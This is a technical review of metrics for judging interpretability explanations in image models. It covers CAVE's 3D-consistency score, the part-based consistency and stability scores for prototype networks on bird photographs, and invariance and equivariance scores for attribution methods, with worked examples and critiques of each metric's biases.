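Pham and colleagues looked at individual photographs to find out why some scores were low. The bicycle score falls from about 0.24 on ordinary photographs to about 0.16 on OOD-CV, and they trace some of this drop to the front-wheel concept activating on the back wheel. They add that the other methods found no consistent bicycle concepts on OOD-CV.

Symmetric objects cause a related problem, which may begin in training. If the two ends of a boat look alike, *Orient Anything* can easily estimate its pose backwards. CAVE then learns the bow's features partly from sterns, and the stern's partly from bows. Pham and colleagues suggest that a concept meant for one side may therefore appear on the other. This lowers 3D-C but doesn't harm classification, because a boat concept adds to the boat score wherever it appears.

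The paper offers this as a hypothesis, noting that 3D-C tends to be lower for classes with larger pose errors while accuracy stays high. The table gives the hypothesis only limited support. Boats fit it well, with the largest pose error and the lowest score. But cars have the smallest error and score only 0.30, while dining tables have the second-largest error and score 0.46. Across the twelve classes, the rank correlation between pose error and 3D-C is about −0.44, which could be chance with so few classes. The small overall gain from using true poses also suggests that flipped training poses are not the main reason for low scores, although they could still matter a lot for boats.

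A more direct test would be to compare the boat scores of two versions of CAVE, one trained with true poses and one with estimated poses. Better pose estimates may also help. *Orient Anything V2* (2026) predicts an object's symmetry from a single image. For example, an object that looks the same after half a turn has two valid fronts. Researchers could at least use these predictions to identify the boats and tables whose estimated poses may be back to front.

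## What can move a 3D-C score when the concept has not changed

The photographs, the mesh and the averaging can each raise or lower a concept's 3D-C score, even when the concept falls on exactly the right part every time. Most of these effects follow from the formula, and Pham and colleagues discuss only a few of them. They differ from cases where the concept itself becomes less consistent and should get a lower score, as when a pose estimator mistakes the stern of a boat for its bow during CAVE's training.

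### Which side faces the camera

A concept might cover the whole visible surface of a car evenly in every photograph. Photographs from the left and right show opposite sides of the car, so the attribution falls on almost entirely different triangles. The score for that pair is close to 0, even though the concept covered the visible surface evenly both times.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a round column. Suppose that the camera is far away and level with the column, and that every pixel on the column gets the same attribution. For two photographs taken from directions φ degrees apart, the share of attribution that falls on the same triangles is

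1 − sin(φ/2)

This is 0.74 for viewing directions 30 degrees apart, 0.50 for 60 degrees, 0.29 for 90 degrees and 0 for opposite sides. Some of the loss comes from surface that only one camera can see. The rest comes from foreshortening, because a triangle seen at a slant covers fewer pixels and so collects less attribution.

With many photographs spread evenly around the column, the average is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. If every photograph is taken from within 30 degrees of the front, it is about 0.83. The column, the model and the concept are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from where the photographs were taken.

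CAVE has 20 concepts per class, so most of them should be much smaller than a whole object. Smaller concepts have a related problem. Photographs of a bicycle from the left show the left face of the front wheel, and photographs from the right show the right face, which consists mostly of other triangles. If a share p of the photographs come from the left and the rest from the right, a perfectly placed front-wheel concept scores about

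p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.68 for a split of 80 to 20. On a car, a front-wheel concept lands on two separate wheels well over a metre apart. A concept for the left front wheel alone would avoid that penalty, but the wheel may be visible in fewer than half of the photographs, and the 50% rule would then exclude the concept.

CAVE's class scores on Pascal3D+ fit this account fairly well. All five household objects score higher than all seven vehicles. The lowest household score is 0.43 (chairs), and the highest vehicle score is 0.39 (trains). People photograph cars and aeroplanes from any side, but they seldom photograph the back of a television or of a sofa against a wall. The account also fits the score of 0.30 for cars, which pose errors could not explain.

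In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, the earlier version of the work, TV monitors scored best of all classes with every method. Some of those methods learn nothing about 3D shape, so the advantage probably comes from the photographs or the mesh rather than from CAVE.

Bottles rank second. A plain bottle looks the same from every side, yet the estimated angle differs from the annotated one by only 7 degrees on average. This suggests that most bottles in the dataset have nearly the same nominal angle. If so, the attribution lands on the same side of the mesh, whichever side of the bottle faced the camera.

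Household objects may also have simpler shapes or coarser meshes, so visibility may not be the whole explanation. But nobody knows the highest score the available views allow, so 0.30 for cars could be close to the best possible result or far below it.

### Small numbers of photographs

Counting each photograph's comparison with itself raised the score of the three bicycle photographs from 0.4 to 0.6. In general,

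3D-C = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average score over the actual pairs)

so photographs whose attributions have nothing in common score 1/n instead of 0. That is 0.33 for three photographs and 0.10 for ten.

The difference is negligible for a class with hundreds of test images, but some groups in OOD-CV, the dataset of unusual photographs, seem to be tiny. In all ten training runs, CAVE's accuracy on objects in unusual poses is exactly 33.33% for dining tables and 75.00% for sofas. We would expect these figures from about three tables and four sofas, although multiples of three and four would also fit. With three photographs, the self-comparisons alone guarantee a score of 0.33, and the published 3D-C for these tables is 0.375. Tables score between 0.39 and 0.41 in the other four categories, so 0.375 may be about right, but it is weak evidence if it rests on three photographs.

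Pham and colleagues conclude that unusual poses reduce consistency the most. Unusual poses are also the smallest category, so this bias from self-comparisons should raise their score the most, and the real drop may be larger than the published one.

Dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² would remove the bias. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, do this in some of their metrics for a related problem, deciding whether several pictures could show the same static 3D scene. For each point of a reconstructed scene, they compare the image features in every pair of different views that show it, then average over those pairs. Points visible in fewer than two views get no score. Under the same rule, a concept found in a single photograph would have no 3D-C score instead of a perfect 1.

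### Attribution that misses the object

The projection discards any attribution on the background, so if a share m of a map lies on the object, its triangle totals sum to m instead of 1. Two such lists of totals can differ by at most 2m, and the score subtracts half of that difference from 1, so it cannot fall below 1 − m. A concept that responds only to the road under a bicycle gets a perfect score because its lists are all zeros and therefore identical.

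*Escaping Plato's Cave* excludes background concepts because their distance would always be 0. This still leaves concepts that fall mostly, but not entirely, on the background. The table shows how three possible rules would score a pair of bicycle photographs.

| Where the attribution falls | Formula as printed | Lists rescaled to sum to 1 | Shared attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the front wheel in one photograph and on the saddle in the other, the rest on the road | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
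| 20% on the same part of the front wheel in both, the rest on the road | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| All on the same part of the front wheel in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All on the road in both | 1 | undefined | 0 |

The published 3D-C scores do not seem to follow the formula as printed. Pham and colleagues report that only 13% of PIP-Net's positive attribution falls on the object, so its 3D-C should be at least 0.87, but its published score on Pascal3D+ is 0.09. The other eight methods they compare with CAVE also score below their minimum. CRAFT, for example, has 42% of its attribution on the object, so it should score at least 0.58, but it scores 0.28. CAVE is the only method in the table whose score is possible under the printed formula. It has 80% of its attribution on the object, which gives a minimum of 0.20, and it scores 0.40.

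The comparison is not exact, because the coverage figures come from the Pascal-Part images and combine all of a method's concepts, while 3D-C leaves out concepts that appear in too few images. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.87 to 0.09.

The most likely explanation is that the software rescales each list after the projection so that the attribution on the object sums to 1. This is an inference from the numbers, because the paper describes no such step. Another possibility is that some averages count missing concepts as zeros, as PIP-Net's score of 0.00 on OOD-CV may suggest. However, CAVE's average under heavy occlusion leaves out the classes without a score, which is evidence against a general rule of counting them as zero.

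Rescaling would stop background attribution from raising the score, but wouldn't make it lower the score. A concept could put 80% of its attribution on the road and still score 1, as in the second row of the table. If the software does rescale, PIP-Net's 3D-C describes only the attribution that lands on the object, which is about an eighth of the total.

The rule in the last column takes the smaller of the two totals for each triangle and adds these up. It gives the same result as 3D-C when all the attribution is on the object, and it cannot exceed m. A simpler safeguard is to read 3D-C together with coverage, which Pham and colleagues report in the same table.

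PIP-Net's rank also changed a great deal between versions of the work. In March 2025, when the scale ran from 0 to 2 and lower was better, PIP-Net scored 1.332, in the middle of the table. That converts to about 0.33 on the new scale, which would be higher than every method except CAVE in the 2026 results, but PIP-Net now comes last. Its coverage also fell, from 0.734 to 0.13, so the change could come from a different model, different attribution maps or a different calculation, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The old figures were at least compatible with the printed formula, which allows a distance of up to 1.468 at a coverage of 0.734.

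### Neighbouring triangles count as different places

Suppose a front-wheel concept falls on one mesh triangle of the rim in the first photograph and on the next triangle, two centimetres away, in the second. The score for the pair is 0, the same as if the attribution had jumped to the saddle. With a coarser mesh, both spots might lie on the same triangle, and the score would be 1.

CAD models typically have a few large triangles on flat surfaces and many small ones on curved surfaces. A television screen may need only two, so a concept's location could shift across half the screen without lowering the score. This may be another reason why TV monitors score so well.

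Very small triangles cause the opposite problem, because each pixel counts towards only one triangle. If the visible side of a mesh has ten times as many triangles as the object has pixels, at most a tenth of those triangles can receive attribution from one photograph. From a slightly different angle, attribution would fall on a mostly different tenth, so even a perfectly placed concept would score only about 0.1. The paper gives no triangle counts, so it isn't clear whether any of the meshes are this fine.

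Because all methods use the same mesh, this is mostly a problem for comparing classes, but it could also favour methods with blurry attribution maps. A two-centimetre shift may leave two sharp spots with no overlap, while two smudges 20 centimetres wide would still overlap by about 90%. The evidence that this matters in practice is weak. Of the six attribution methods tested on CAVE, Grad-CAM normally produces the coarsest maps, but it got the lowest 3D-C.

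A transport distance would take account of how far the attribution has moved. It treats one list as piles of earth on the mesh and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into the other list, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance:

T = min Σ over triangles q, r of (amount moved from q to r) × (distance from q to r)

In the earlier example of bicycle photographs A, B and C, suppose the front rim and front hub are 0.15 bicycle lengths apart and both are 0.6 lengths from the rear wheel. Turning A into B moves 0.2 of the attribution from the rim to the hub, a transport distance of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Turning A into C moves 0.8 to the rear wheel, a transport distance of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second change is four times as large as the first when measured by half the L1 distance, and 16 times as large when measured by transport distance. The transport result seems closer to how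 a person would judge the two changes.

A transport distance would also help with thin objects, such as a bicycle wheel, whose two faces are only a few centimetres apart in a straight line, but it wouldn't help with the left and right front wheels of a car. It also takes much longer to compute, and its basic form requires lists with equal totals, so researchers would still have to decide how to handle the background. A faster option is to merge the triangles into patches of roughly equal area and report the score for several patch sizes.

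### Averages over different classes

The published averages for CAVE under occlusion fall from 0.287 to 0.211 and then only to 0.200, as if the last step hardly mattered. But the four classes that drop out of the average at the highest level had all scored below average at the level before. The remaining eight classes give a different picture:

| Share of the object covered | Published average | Same eight classes at every level |
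|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 0.465 |
| 20–40% | 0.287 | 0.339 |
| 40–60% | 0.211 | 0.253 |
| 60–80% | 0.200 | 0.166 |

On these eight classes, the last step lowers the score by about a third instead of a twentieth. The published score of 0.200 is higher than the average of the eight published class scores, 0.166. This may be because low-scoring classes dropped out in some of the ten training runs and Pham and colleagues averaged over classes within each run first.

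How missing classes are treated also affects CAVE's lead over ProtoPNet under occlusion, 0.23 to 0.21. Counting CAVE's four missing classes as zeros would lower its score to about 0.20. ProtoPNet's score might fall too if it has missing classes, so this does not necessarily reverse the ranking, but a lead of 0.02 is too small to rely on if there is much uncertainty about the averaging.

OOD-CV lacks bottles and TV monitors, and correcting for this reduces the apparent loss. On the ten classes it includes, CAVE averages 0.335 on ordinary photographs, compared with the published average of 0.404. On OOD-CV's unusual photographs, it averages 0.235. The loss on matched classes is therefore 0.10, while the published averages suggest about 0.17. Around two-fifths of the apparent loss comes from the change of classes.

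The matched loss also varies widely by object class. Cars fall from 0.30 to about 0.16 and chairs from 0.43 to about 0.23, but dining tables fall only from 0.46 to about 0.39.

The same kind of selection happens among the concepts within a class, and the published figures do not allow a correction for it. The 50% rule excludes a concept that disappears from most of the occluded photographs. The model can still detect the remaining concepts, so their average may stay high even if half of the original concepts have gone. One version of Paul and colleagues' score avoids a similar problem by keeping every attempted picture in the denominator, so a picture that the software fails to reconstruct counts as zero. A similar rule for 3D-C would have to distinguish a concept that the model missed from a part that was completely hidden, because only the first is a failure.

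### A classifier trained with the same kind of information

CAVE uses object poses to learn its concepts, and 3D-C uses object poses to score them. One could object that this favours CAVE over most of the prototype networks, which learn without poses.

One reply is that this advantage is intended. CAVE is supposed to tie its concepts to places on the object, and a metric that couldn't detect whether it does would be useless. The four methods applied to NOVUM also used true poses, while CAVE's main results come from estimated ones. If pose training were enough for a high score, those four methods should have scored at least as high as CAVE.

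That reply is valid but incomplete, because the four methods use the pose information less directly than CAVE does. CAVE's concepts come from patches of a 3D surface, while the other methods' concepts come from patterns in what the network computes from photographs. Pham and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that concepts from the 3D volumes formed much better separated clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.34 against 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. They do not report 3D-C for that comparison. Reporting it, with the same network and attribution rule, would show how much of CAVE's lead comes from clustering on the surface.

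Pham and colleagues' localisation score, which compares concepts with hand-labelled parts and uses neither poses nor meshes, gives some independent support for CAVE's lead on 3D-C. CAVE scores 0.28, the two best prototype networks score 0.25 each, and CRAFT scores 0.18. CAVE's lead is smaller here than on 3D-C.

The circularity would be more serious on a dataset without true poses, where the same estimator could supply the poses for both training and scoring. If the estimator reversed the same kinds of boats each time, CAVE would learn a "bow" concept that responds to the stern of those boats. The reversed mesh would then put the attribution back on the bow, so the two errors would cancel and the concept would look consistent. Scoring with true poses, where a dataset has them, avoids this.

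### Controls that would separate the effects

Renderings of a single 3D object would isolate the effect of viewpoint, and they would also provide correct poses and a mesh that fits the object exactly. Researchers could then introduce one error at a time while keeping the attribution maps fixed. They could measure the effect of a poorly fitting shape by scoring the same maps on the standard mesh for the class. They could measure the effect of a wrong pose by rotating the mesh by 7 degrees, the average pose error for cars, or 27 degrees, the average for boats.

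For ordinary photographs, one could compare each pair only on the triangles that both cameras see. For two views of the round column 60 degrees apart, this raises the whole-object concept's score from 0.50 to 0.67. Foreshortening causes the rest of the loss, which disappears if each triangle gets its average attribution per pixel multiplied by its true area, instead of the sum over its pixels.

However, this comparison can hide real failures. If a concept falls on the headlights in a front view and on the rear lights in a back view, none of its attribution lies on triangles that both photographs show, so the comparison excludes the pair. The score therefore needs to be reported with the share of attribution that the comparison used. Paul and colleagues combine two such numbers in one metric, multiplying the agreement between depth estimates by the share of pixels that have a usable estimate.

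A researcher could use an artificial concept to find the highest score that a class's photographs allow. They would mark a patch of the mesh, such as the front wheel, project it into every test photograph with the true pose, and use the visible part as the attribution map. The projection puts this concept in the right place in every photograph, so any score below 1 comes from the views, the mesh or the formula.

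A round blob in the centre of every photograph could serve as a null baseline for 3D-C. People usually point the camera at the object, so the blob would nearly always land on the middle of a television's screen, but on a car it might land on a door, the bonnet or the boot, depending on the viewpoint. An even map over the whole photograph could also serve as a baseline. If the software rescales the lists, this map behaves like the whole-object concept, which scored 0.36 on a column seen from all sides and 0.83 on one seen from the front. Real meshes may give much lower values, and the published scores of around 0.10 for some methods suggest that methods don't automatically score high.

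Paul and colleagues show why such checks are worth doing. They tested existing metrics on sets of images that could not all show the same scene, including mixtures of unrelated scenes and pure random noise. Metrics built on learned 3D reconstruction models could still give these sets high consistency scores, because those models produce a dense 3D shape from almost any input. A mesh has a similar weakness, since any attribution can be projected onto it. The benchmark from Paul and colleagues also increases the corruption in steps, from one unrelated image to a random mixture. A similar test for 3D-C could replace one attribution map, then a third of them, then all of them with maps for other concepts, and check that the score falls each time.

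A ceiling and a floor for each class would make the scores much easier to compare. Suppose the floor and ceiling were 0.25 and 0.45 for cars, and 0.75 and 0.95 for TV monitors. CAVE's scores of 0.30 for cars and 0.80 for TV monitors would then both lie a quarter of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and the gap of 0.50 would come entirely from the photographs and the meshes.

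## Scores based on labelled parts: prototype networks

Researchers can also compare explanations by the names of the parts they fall on. The crown of a bird's head has the same name whether it is seen from the left or the right, although the two views would show largely different triangles of a mesh. The best-known scores of this kind test prototype networks, mostly on photographs of birds.

### How ProtoPNet explains a prediction

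*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, on which most later prototype networks build. Chen, Li and colleagues wanted a network that identifies a bird roughly as an ornithologist would, by pointing to parts of it and comparing them with known examples. ProtoPNet trains on photographs labelled only by species, with no labels for parts.

ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, typically 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It also has a set of prototypes, usually ten per species, which are vectors of the same length. The similarity between a prototype and a location in the grid is

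log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid and adds these up with weights, which are positive for the prototype's own species and negative for the others.

Late in training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest feature vector from a training photograph of its species, so users can see every prototype as a real image patch. The explanation shows this patch next to the new photograph, with a box around the region that is supposed to look like it.

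The claim is easy to test. If a prototype represents a sparrow's head, it should match the head in other photographs of that sparrow, and adding faint noise to a photograph should not move the match to the belly. Training a network on species names does not guarantee either result.

### Matching prototypes to bird parts

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) turns these two expectations into a consistency score and a stability score. The paper mainly uses CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species in which annotators marked body parts with points. Its supplement (Huang, 2023) lists 15 parts, including the beak, crown, throat and tail, with separate labels for the left and right eye, leg and wing.

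Both scores begin by matching a prototype to the labelled parts:

1. Enlarge the prototype's similarity grid to the size of the photograph and find the highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point.
3. Record which of the 15 labelled points lie inside the box.

For the consistency score, Huang and colleagues do this for every test photograph of the prototype's species. The prototype counts as consistent if any single part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. With 30 photographs, a prototype passes if its box contains the beak in 26 of them (87%), but fails if its most frequent part appears in only 23 (77%). The score is the percentage of prototypes that pass.

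For the stability score, they add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and draw the box again. The result counts as stable only if exactly the same parts are inside. The score is the percentage of photographs for which this holds, averaged over all prototypes. These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone, the network that produces the features:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
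|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency ranges from 15.1 to 31.6, so more than two-thirds of its prototypes fail the test with each backbone. This is a serious problem for a method that people had mostly judged by a few attractive examples. Consistency also depends heavily on the backbone. Deformable ProtoPNet scores 39.9 with one and 61.4 with another.

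Huang and colleagues note that more accurate networks generally score higher on both measures. They argue, plausibly, that mismatched parts should also harm accuracy, but later results show that the scores do not always rise with accuracy.

### Moving a head to the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* how fragile ProtoPNet's matches can be. They took correctly classified photographs of birds and searched for small pixel changes that would lower a prototype's similarity at its original location and raise it elsewhere. No pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with even higher similarity, and the network still classified the bird correctly.

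They then tried this on 200 photographs for each of two networks, using the five most active prototypes in each photograph. It worked for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. These figures are higher than the rate for a single prototype because only one success in five was required. Training the networks on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

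In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a much more ordinary change, JPEG compression. They heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and trained the networks on the resulting mixture, which could also arise when a dataset combines several sources. They then tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of the same species. The compressed and uncompressed versions look nearly identical to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply.

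Accuracy over all 200 species fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the entire loss came from the species with compressed training images. Their accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points, depending on the backbone. The networks had evidently learned to recognise these species largely by their compression artefacts, while the explanations showed matching bird parts.

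Here, the instability was useful because it exposed something the model relied on. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the similarities much less erratic and brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs to 76–78%.

### Evidence from outside the box

A prototype can also stay on the right part while depending on pixels elsewhere. Each feature vector in the grid summarises a large area of the photograph, often much larger than the box users see. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by changing only the pixels outside the box.

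For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the most active prototype and drew the smallest box containing the top 10% of its similarity map. They then searched in 40 steps for a change outside the box that would lower the prototype's activation. If the box contained all the evidence, the activation would stay the same.

| Network | Change in box location | Loss of activation | Rival prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before and after |
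|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

The change in location is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers. The rivals are prototypes of other species that become more active than the original prototype.

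ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its activation, although nothing inside its box had changed. TesNet did much better. Sacha and colleagues suspect this is mainly because of how it computes similarity, since removing its special training terms made little difference. Percentage losses are hard to compare because the networks measure similarity on different scales, but TesNet also did best on the count of rivals, which depends only on rank.

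Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by covering random rectangles of the training images and penalising any change in a prototype's map when everything outside its active area was hidden. This cut ProtoPNet's loss of activation to 1.7% and its change in location to 8.5%, with almost no effect on its original accuracy. ProtoPool's boxes still moved nearly as much as before.

The box may also miss the most important pixels. In an example from Xu-Darme (2023), removing the pixels highlighted by the enlarged similarity map hardly changed a prototype's similarity, while removing 1% of the image, chosen with a version of SmoothGrad, cut it to about 15% of its original value. Huang and colleagues' scores check only where the similarity map peaks, so they cannot detect this kind of error. A prototype could get a perfect score because its map always peaks on the beak, even if it responds mainly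 to the sky around it.

### Recent results on the same scores

Researchers still use both scores. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) compare their network with six others on the bird photographs. LucidPPN has the highest consistency at 71.2, with a stability of 66.3. PIP-Net has the highest stability at 89.7, with a consistency of 49.8. OPAL is second on both measures in their table, with a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9.

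The table behind that ranking leaves out Huang and colleagues' own network, which reached a consistency of 62.1 with a ResNet-152 backbone and would have moved OPAL down to third place. The rows for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match the old ResNet-152 results, while OPAL's accuracy in the accompanying tests matches that of its version with a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Some of OPAL's lead over the older networks may therefore come from the backbone.

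Comparing two versions of OPAL is more informative. Carretero and colleagues removed the two components that make each prototype focus on a single, separate location. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. The scores therefore measure something that accuracy misses. LucidPPN also suggests this, since it has the highest consistency but an accuracy of only 81.5%. However, its training uses automatically generated part masks, so it learns from the same kind of information that the consistency score rewards, much as CAVE learns from poses.

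PIP-Net's stability score also needs caution, because the formula counts a box as stable if it contains no labelled part before or after the noise is added. A prototype that always fires on empty sky would therefore score 100%. Nauta (2023) reports that PIP-Net's prototypes correlate with labelled parts, even though the network learns without them. But *ProtoMask*, a 2025 study of prototype networks, concludes that PIP-Net focuses mostly on the background, and PIP-Net had the lowest 3D-C of all the methods compared with CAVE.

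Such prototypes could explain only part of PIP-Net's result. Even if every inconsistent prototype were perfectly stable, the consistent half would need an average stability of at least 79% for the overall score to reach 89.7. Reporting how often the box is empty would show how much the background contributes.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) finds that consistency is generally low, with PIP-Net scoring slightly higher than the other networks, and concludes that prototypes tend to cover several parts instead of one. *ProtoMask* (2025) reports the lowest consistency for its own network, which depends on automatic segmentation, and attributes the low score to segmentations that differ between images of the same class.

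### How the labels and the box affect the score

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calls the 72-pixel box and the 80% threshold arbitrary. If every prototype has its best part in the box 79% of the time, the consistency score is 0, and at 80% it is 100. The paper proposes averaging the percentages instead, which would give 79 and 80.

The size of the box has a more complicated effect. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so a prototype that fires at a random spot would contain any given part in its box about 10% of the time and would almost never count as consistent. A larger box contains more parts. If it were as large as the photograph, it would contain every visible part wherever the prototype fired, so nearly every prototype would be consistent and all of them would be stable. A box of one pixel would almost always be empty, so consistency would be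 close to 0 but stability close to 100.

The scores also depend on the number of labels. If a prototype falls on the beak in half of the photographs and on the nape in the other half, and the box is too small to contain both, the prototype fails. It would pass with 100% if the annotators had used a single label for the head. The stability score is also stricter where labels are close together. If noise moves the peak by one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, or 32 pixels, a box centred on the tail still contains the tail, because the box extends 36 pixels in each direction. A box on the head has up to seven labelled points near its centre or edges and will probably lose or gain at least one.

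Pham and colleagues object to labelled parts because a sensible concept may cross the boundaries people draw. That objection applies only partly here. A prototype for the patch between the throat and the breast could easily pass, because the box is large enough to contain one or both points. But in a closer photograph, both points might be 45 pixels from the peak and fall outside the box, so the same concept would pass or fail depending on how large the bird appears. A concept for streaked feathers, which can be anywhere on the body, would probably fail even if the network detected it reliably.

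A network can also score well when its prototypes duplicate each other. If all ten prototypes for a species land on the head, all ten can be consistent, although together they explain little more than one would. Carretero and colleagues measure this duplication separately by counting how many different grid locations a species' prototypes pick out. They report a collapse score, where 100% means that all the prototypes share one location. On the bird photographs, it was 77% without the component that makes prototypes compete for locations and 2% with it. The number of prototypes can also affect the results. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses three per class and reports that using more would increase its advantage on these scores.

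The centre of the image would be a useful null baseline here, as with 3D-C. A prototype that always fires there would have a stability of exactly 100, better than any published network. Its consistency might also be well above 0, because the evaluation crops each photograph to the bird, so the centre will often contain a wing or the breast.

Better labels solve some of these problems. *Tell me why* (2025) computes both scores on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts are known precisely. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses no fixed list of parts and instead asks people whether a prototype's patches show one concept or several, with 18 participants for each of three datasets, including cars and pets. People can recognise streaked feathers as one concept wherever they appear, but their judgments are slower to collect and harder to reproduce.

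### What a mesh gains and loses

3D-C uses a mesh, so it doesn't need a list of parts, a box or a pass mark. It can give a full score to a concept that stays between the throat and the breast, and it uses the whole attribution map instead of its highest point. It also needs much less manual work for each photograph. Annotators placed up to 15 points on each of nearly 12,000 bird photographs, while 3D-C needs one mesh per class and a pose for each image, which software can estimate.

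Labels can follow a body that changes shape. When a bird takes off, the point for a wing moves with the wing, while a rigid mesh keeps its shape, so labels are the better choice for birds. Labels can also treat different surfaces as the same part, although the bird labels do this only for some parts. They separate "left wing" from "right wing", so a prototype that finds whichever wing faces the camera may fail the consistency test. Similarly, a front-wheel concept loses points on 3D-C when the camera moves to the other side of the car.

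A researcher could combine the two by labelling the regions of each mesh once and projecting the labels into every photograph. Both front wheels could then share a label, and nobody would have to mark the parts in each image. The score would again depend on where someone drew the boundaries, but it would take little work to repeat it with coarser and finer regions and check whether the ranking of the methods changed.

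## Shifts, rotations and reorderings: when the explanation should move with the input

When a researcher makes a second image by shifting the first, the shift determines exactly where each pixel went. The researcher therefore doesn't need the part labels or meshes that help match places on an object across two different photographs. If a photograph moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct attribution map should usually move 20 pixels to the right too. Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would count that movement as an error.

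### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels with brightness values (0, 2, 1, 0), and a model adds up the squares of these values, which gives 5. To explain the output, we set each pixel to 0 in turn and record how far the output falls. This gives the attribution map (0, 4, 1, 0).

Now we shift the image one pixel to the right, wrapping the pixel at the right edge around to the left. The image becomes (0, 0, 2, 1), the output is still 5, and the map is (0, 0, 4, 1). The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.24, although both are correct. If we move the first map one pixel to the right before comparing them, the similarity is 1.

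Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define a score for each kind of comparison. An explanation is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes, and equivariant if it changes in step with the input:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g in G of s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g in G of s[e(gx), g e(x)]

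- x is the input and e(x) is its explanation.
- G is a symmetry group, a set of changes that one can undo and combine without leaving the set, such as the four possible shifts of the four-pixel image. |G| is the number of changes in it.
- gx is the input after the change g, and g e(x) is the original explanation after the same change.
- s is a similarity, normally the cosine. For yes-or-no explanations it is the share of answers that match.

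For the four-pixel image, the invariance score is 0.37 and the equivariance score is 1.

Attribution maps should be equivariant, but some other explanations should be invariant, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction or a list of the concepts in an image. If a photograph is shifted, a map of where the front wheel is should shift with it, but the answer to whether there is a front wheel should stay the same.

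### The model must respect the symmetry

Both scores assume that the model gives the same output before and after the change. Suppose a different model uses only the second pixel and squares it. For (0, 2, 1, 0) its map is (0, 4, 0, 0). If we shift the image one pixel to the left, to (2, 1, 0, 0), the map becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The attribution correctly stays on the second pixel, but the equivariance score would be high only if it moved to the first, so this pair gets a similarity of 0.

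Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore mostly tested networks whose design guarantees the symmetry. Their network for film reviews, for example, only counts words, so word order cannot affect its output.

| Data | Change | Is the model invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Shifts in time, with wraparound | Exactly |
| Molecules | Reordering the atoms | Exactly |
| 3D point clouds | Reordering the 1,000 points | Exactly |
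| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Exactly |
| Clothing images | Shifts | Exactly |
| Photographs (CIFAR100 and STL10) | Quarter turns and reflections | Approximately |

There are far too many ways to reorder 1,000 points to try them all, so for the point clouds and molecules they averaged over 50 random orders.

### Which methods passed

With an exactly invariant model, any score below 1 is the explanation method's fault. The results depended mainly on what each method uses to compute its explanation:

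| Type of explanation | Passed | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Integrated Gradients and feature ablation, with a baseline of zeros | Gradient Shap and feature permutation |
| Influential training examples | Influence Functions and TracIn, which use the model's loss | SimplEx and representation similarity, when they use layers that still track position or order |
| Concept detectors | CAV and CAR, on layers after the network has pooled over all positions | CAV and CAR, on earlier layers |

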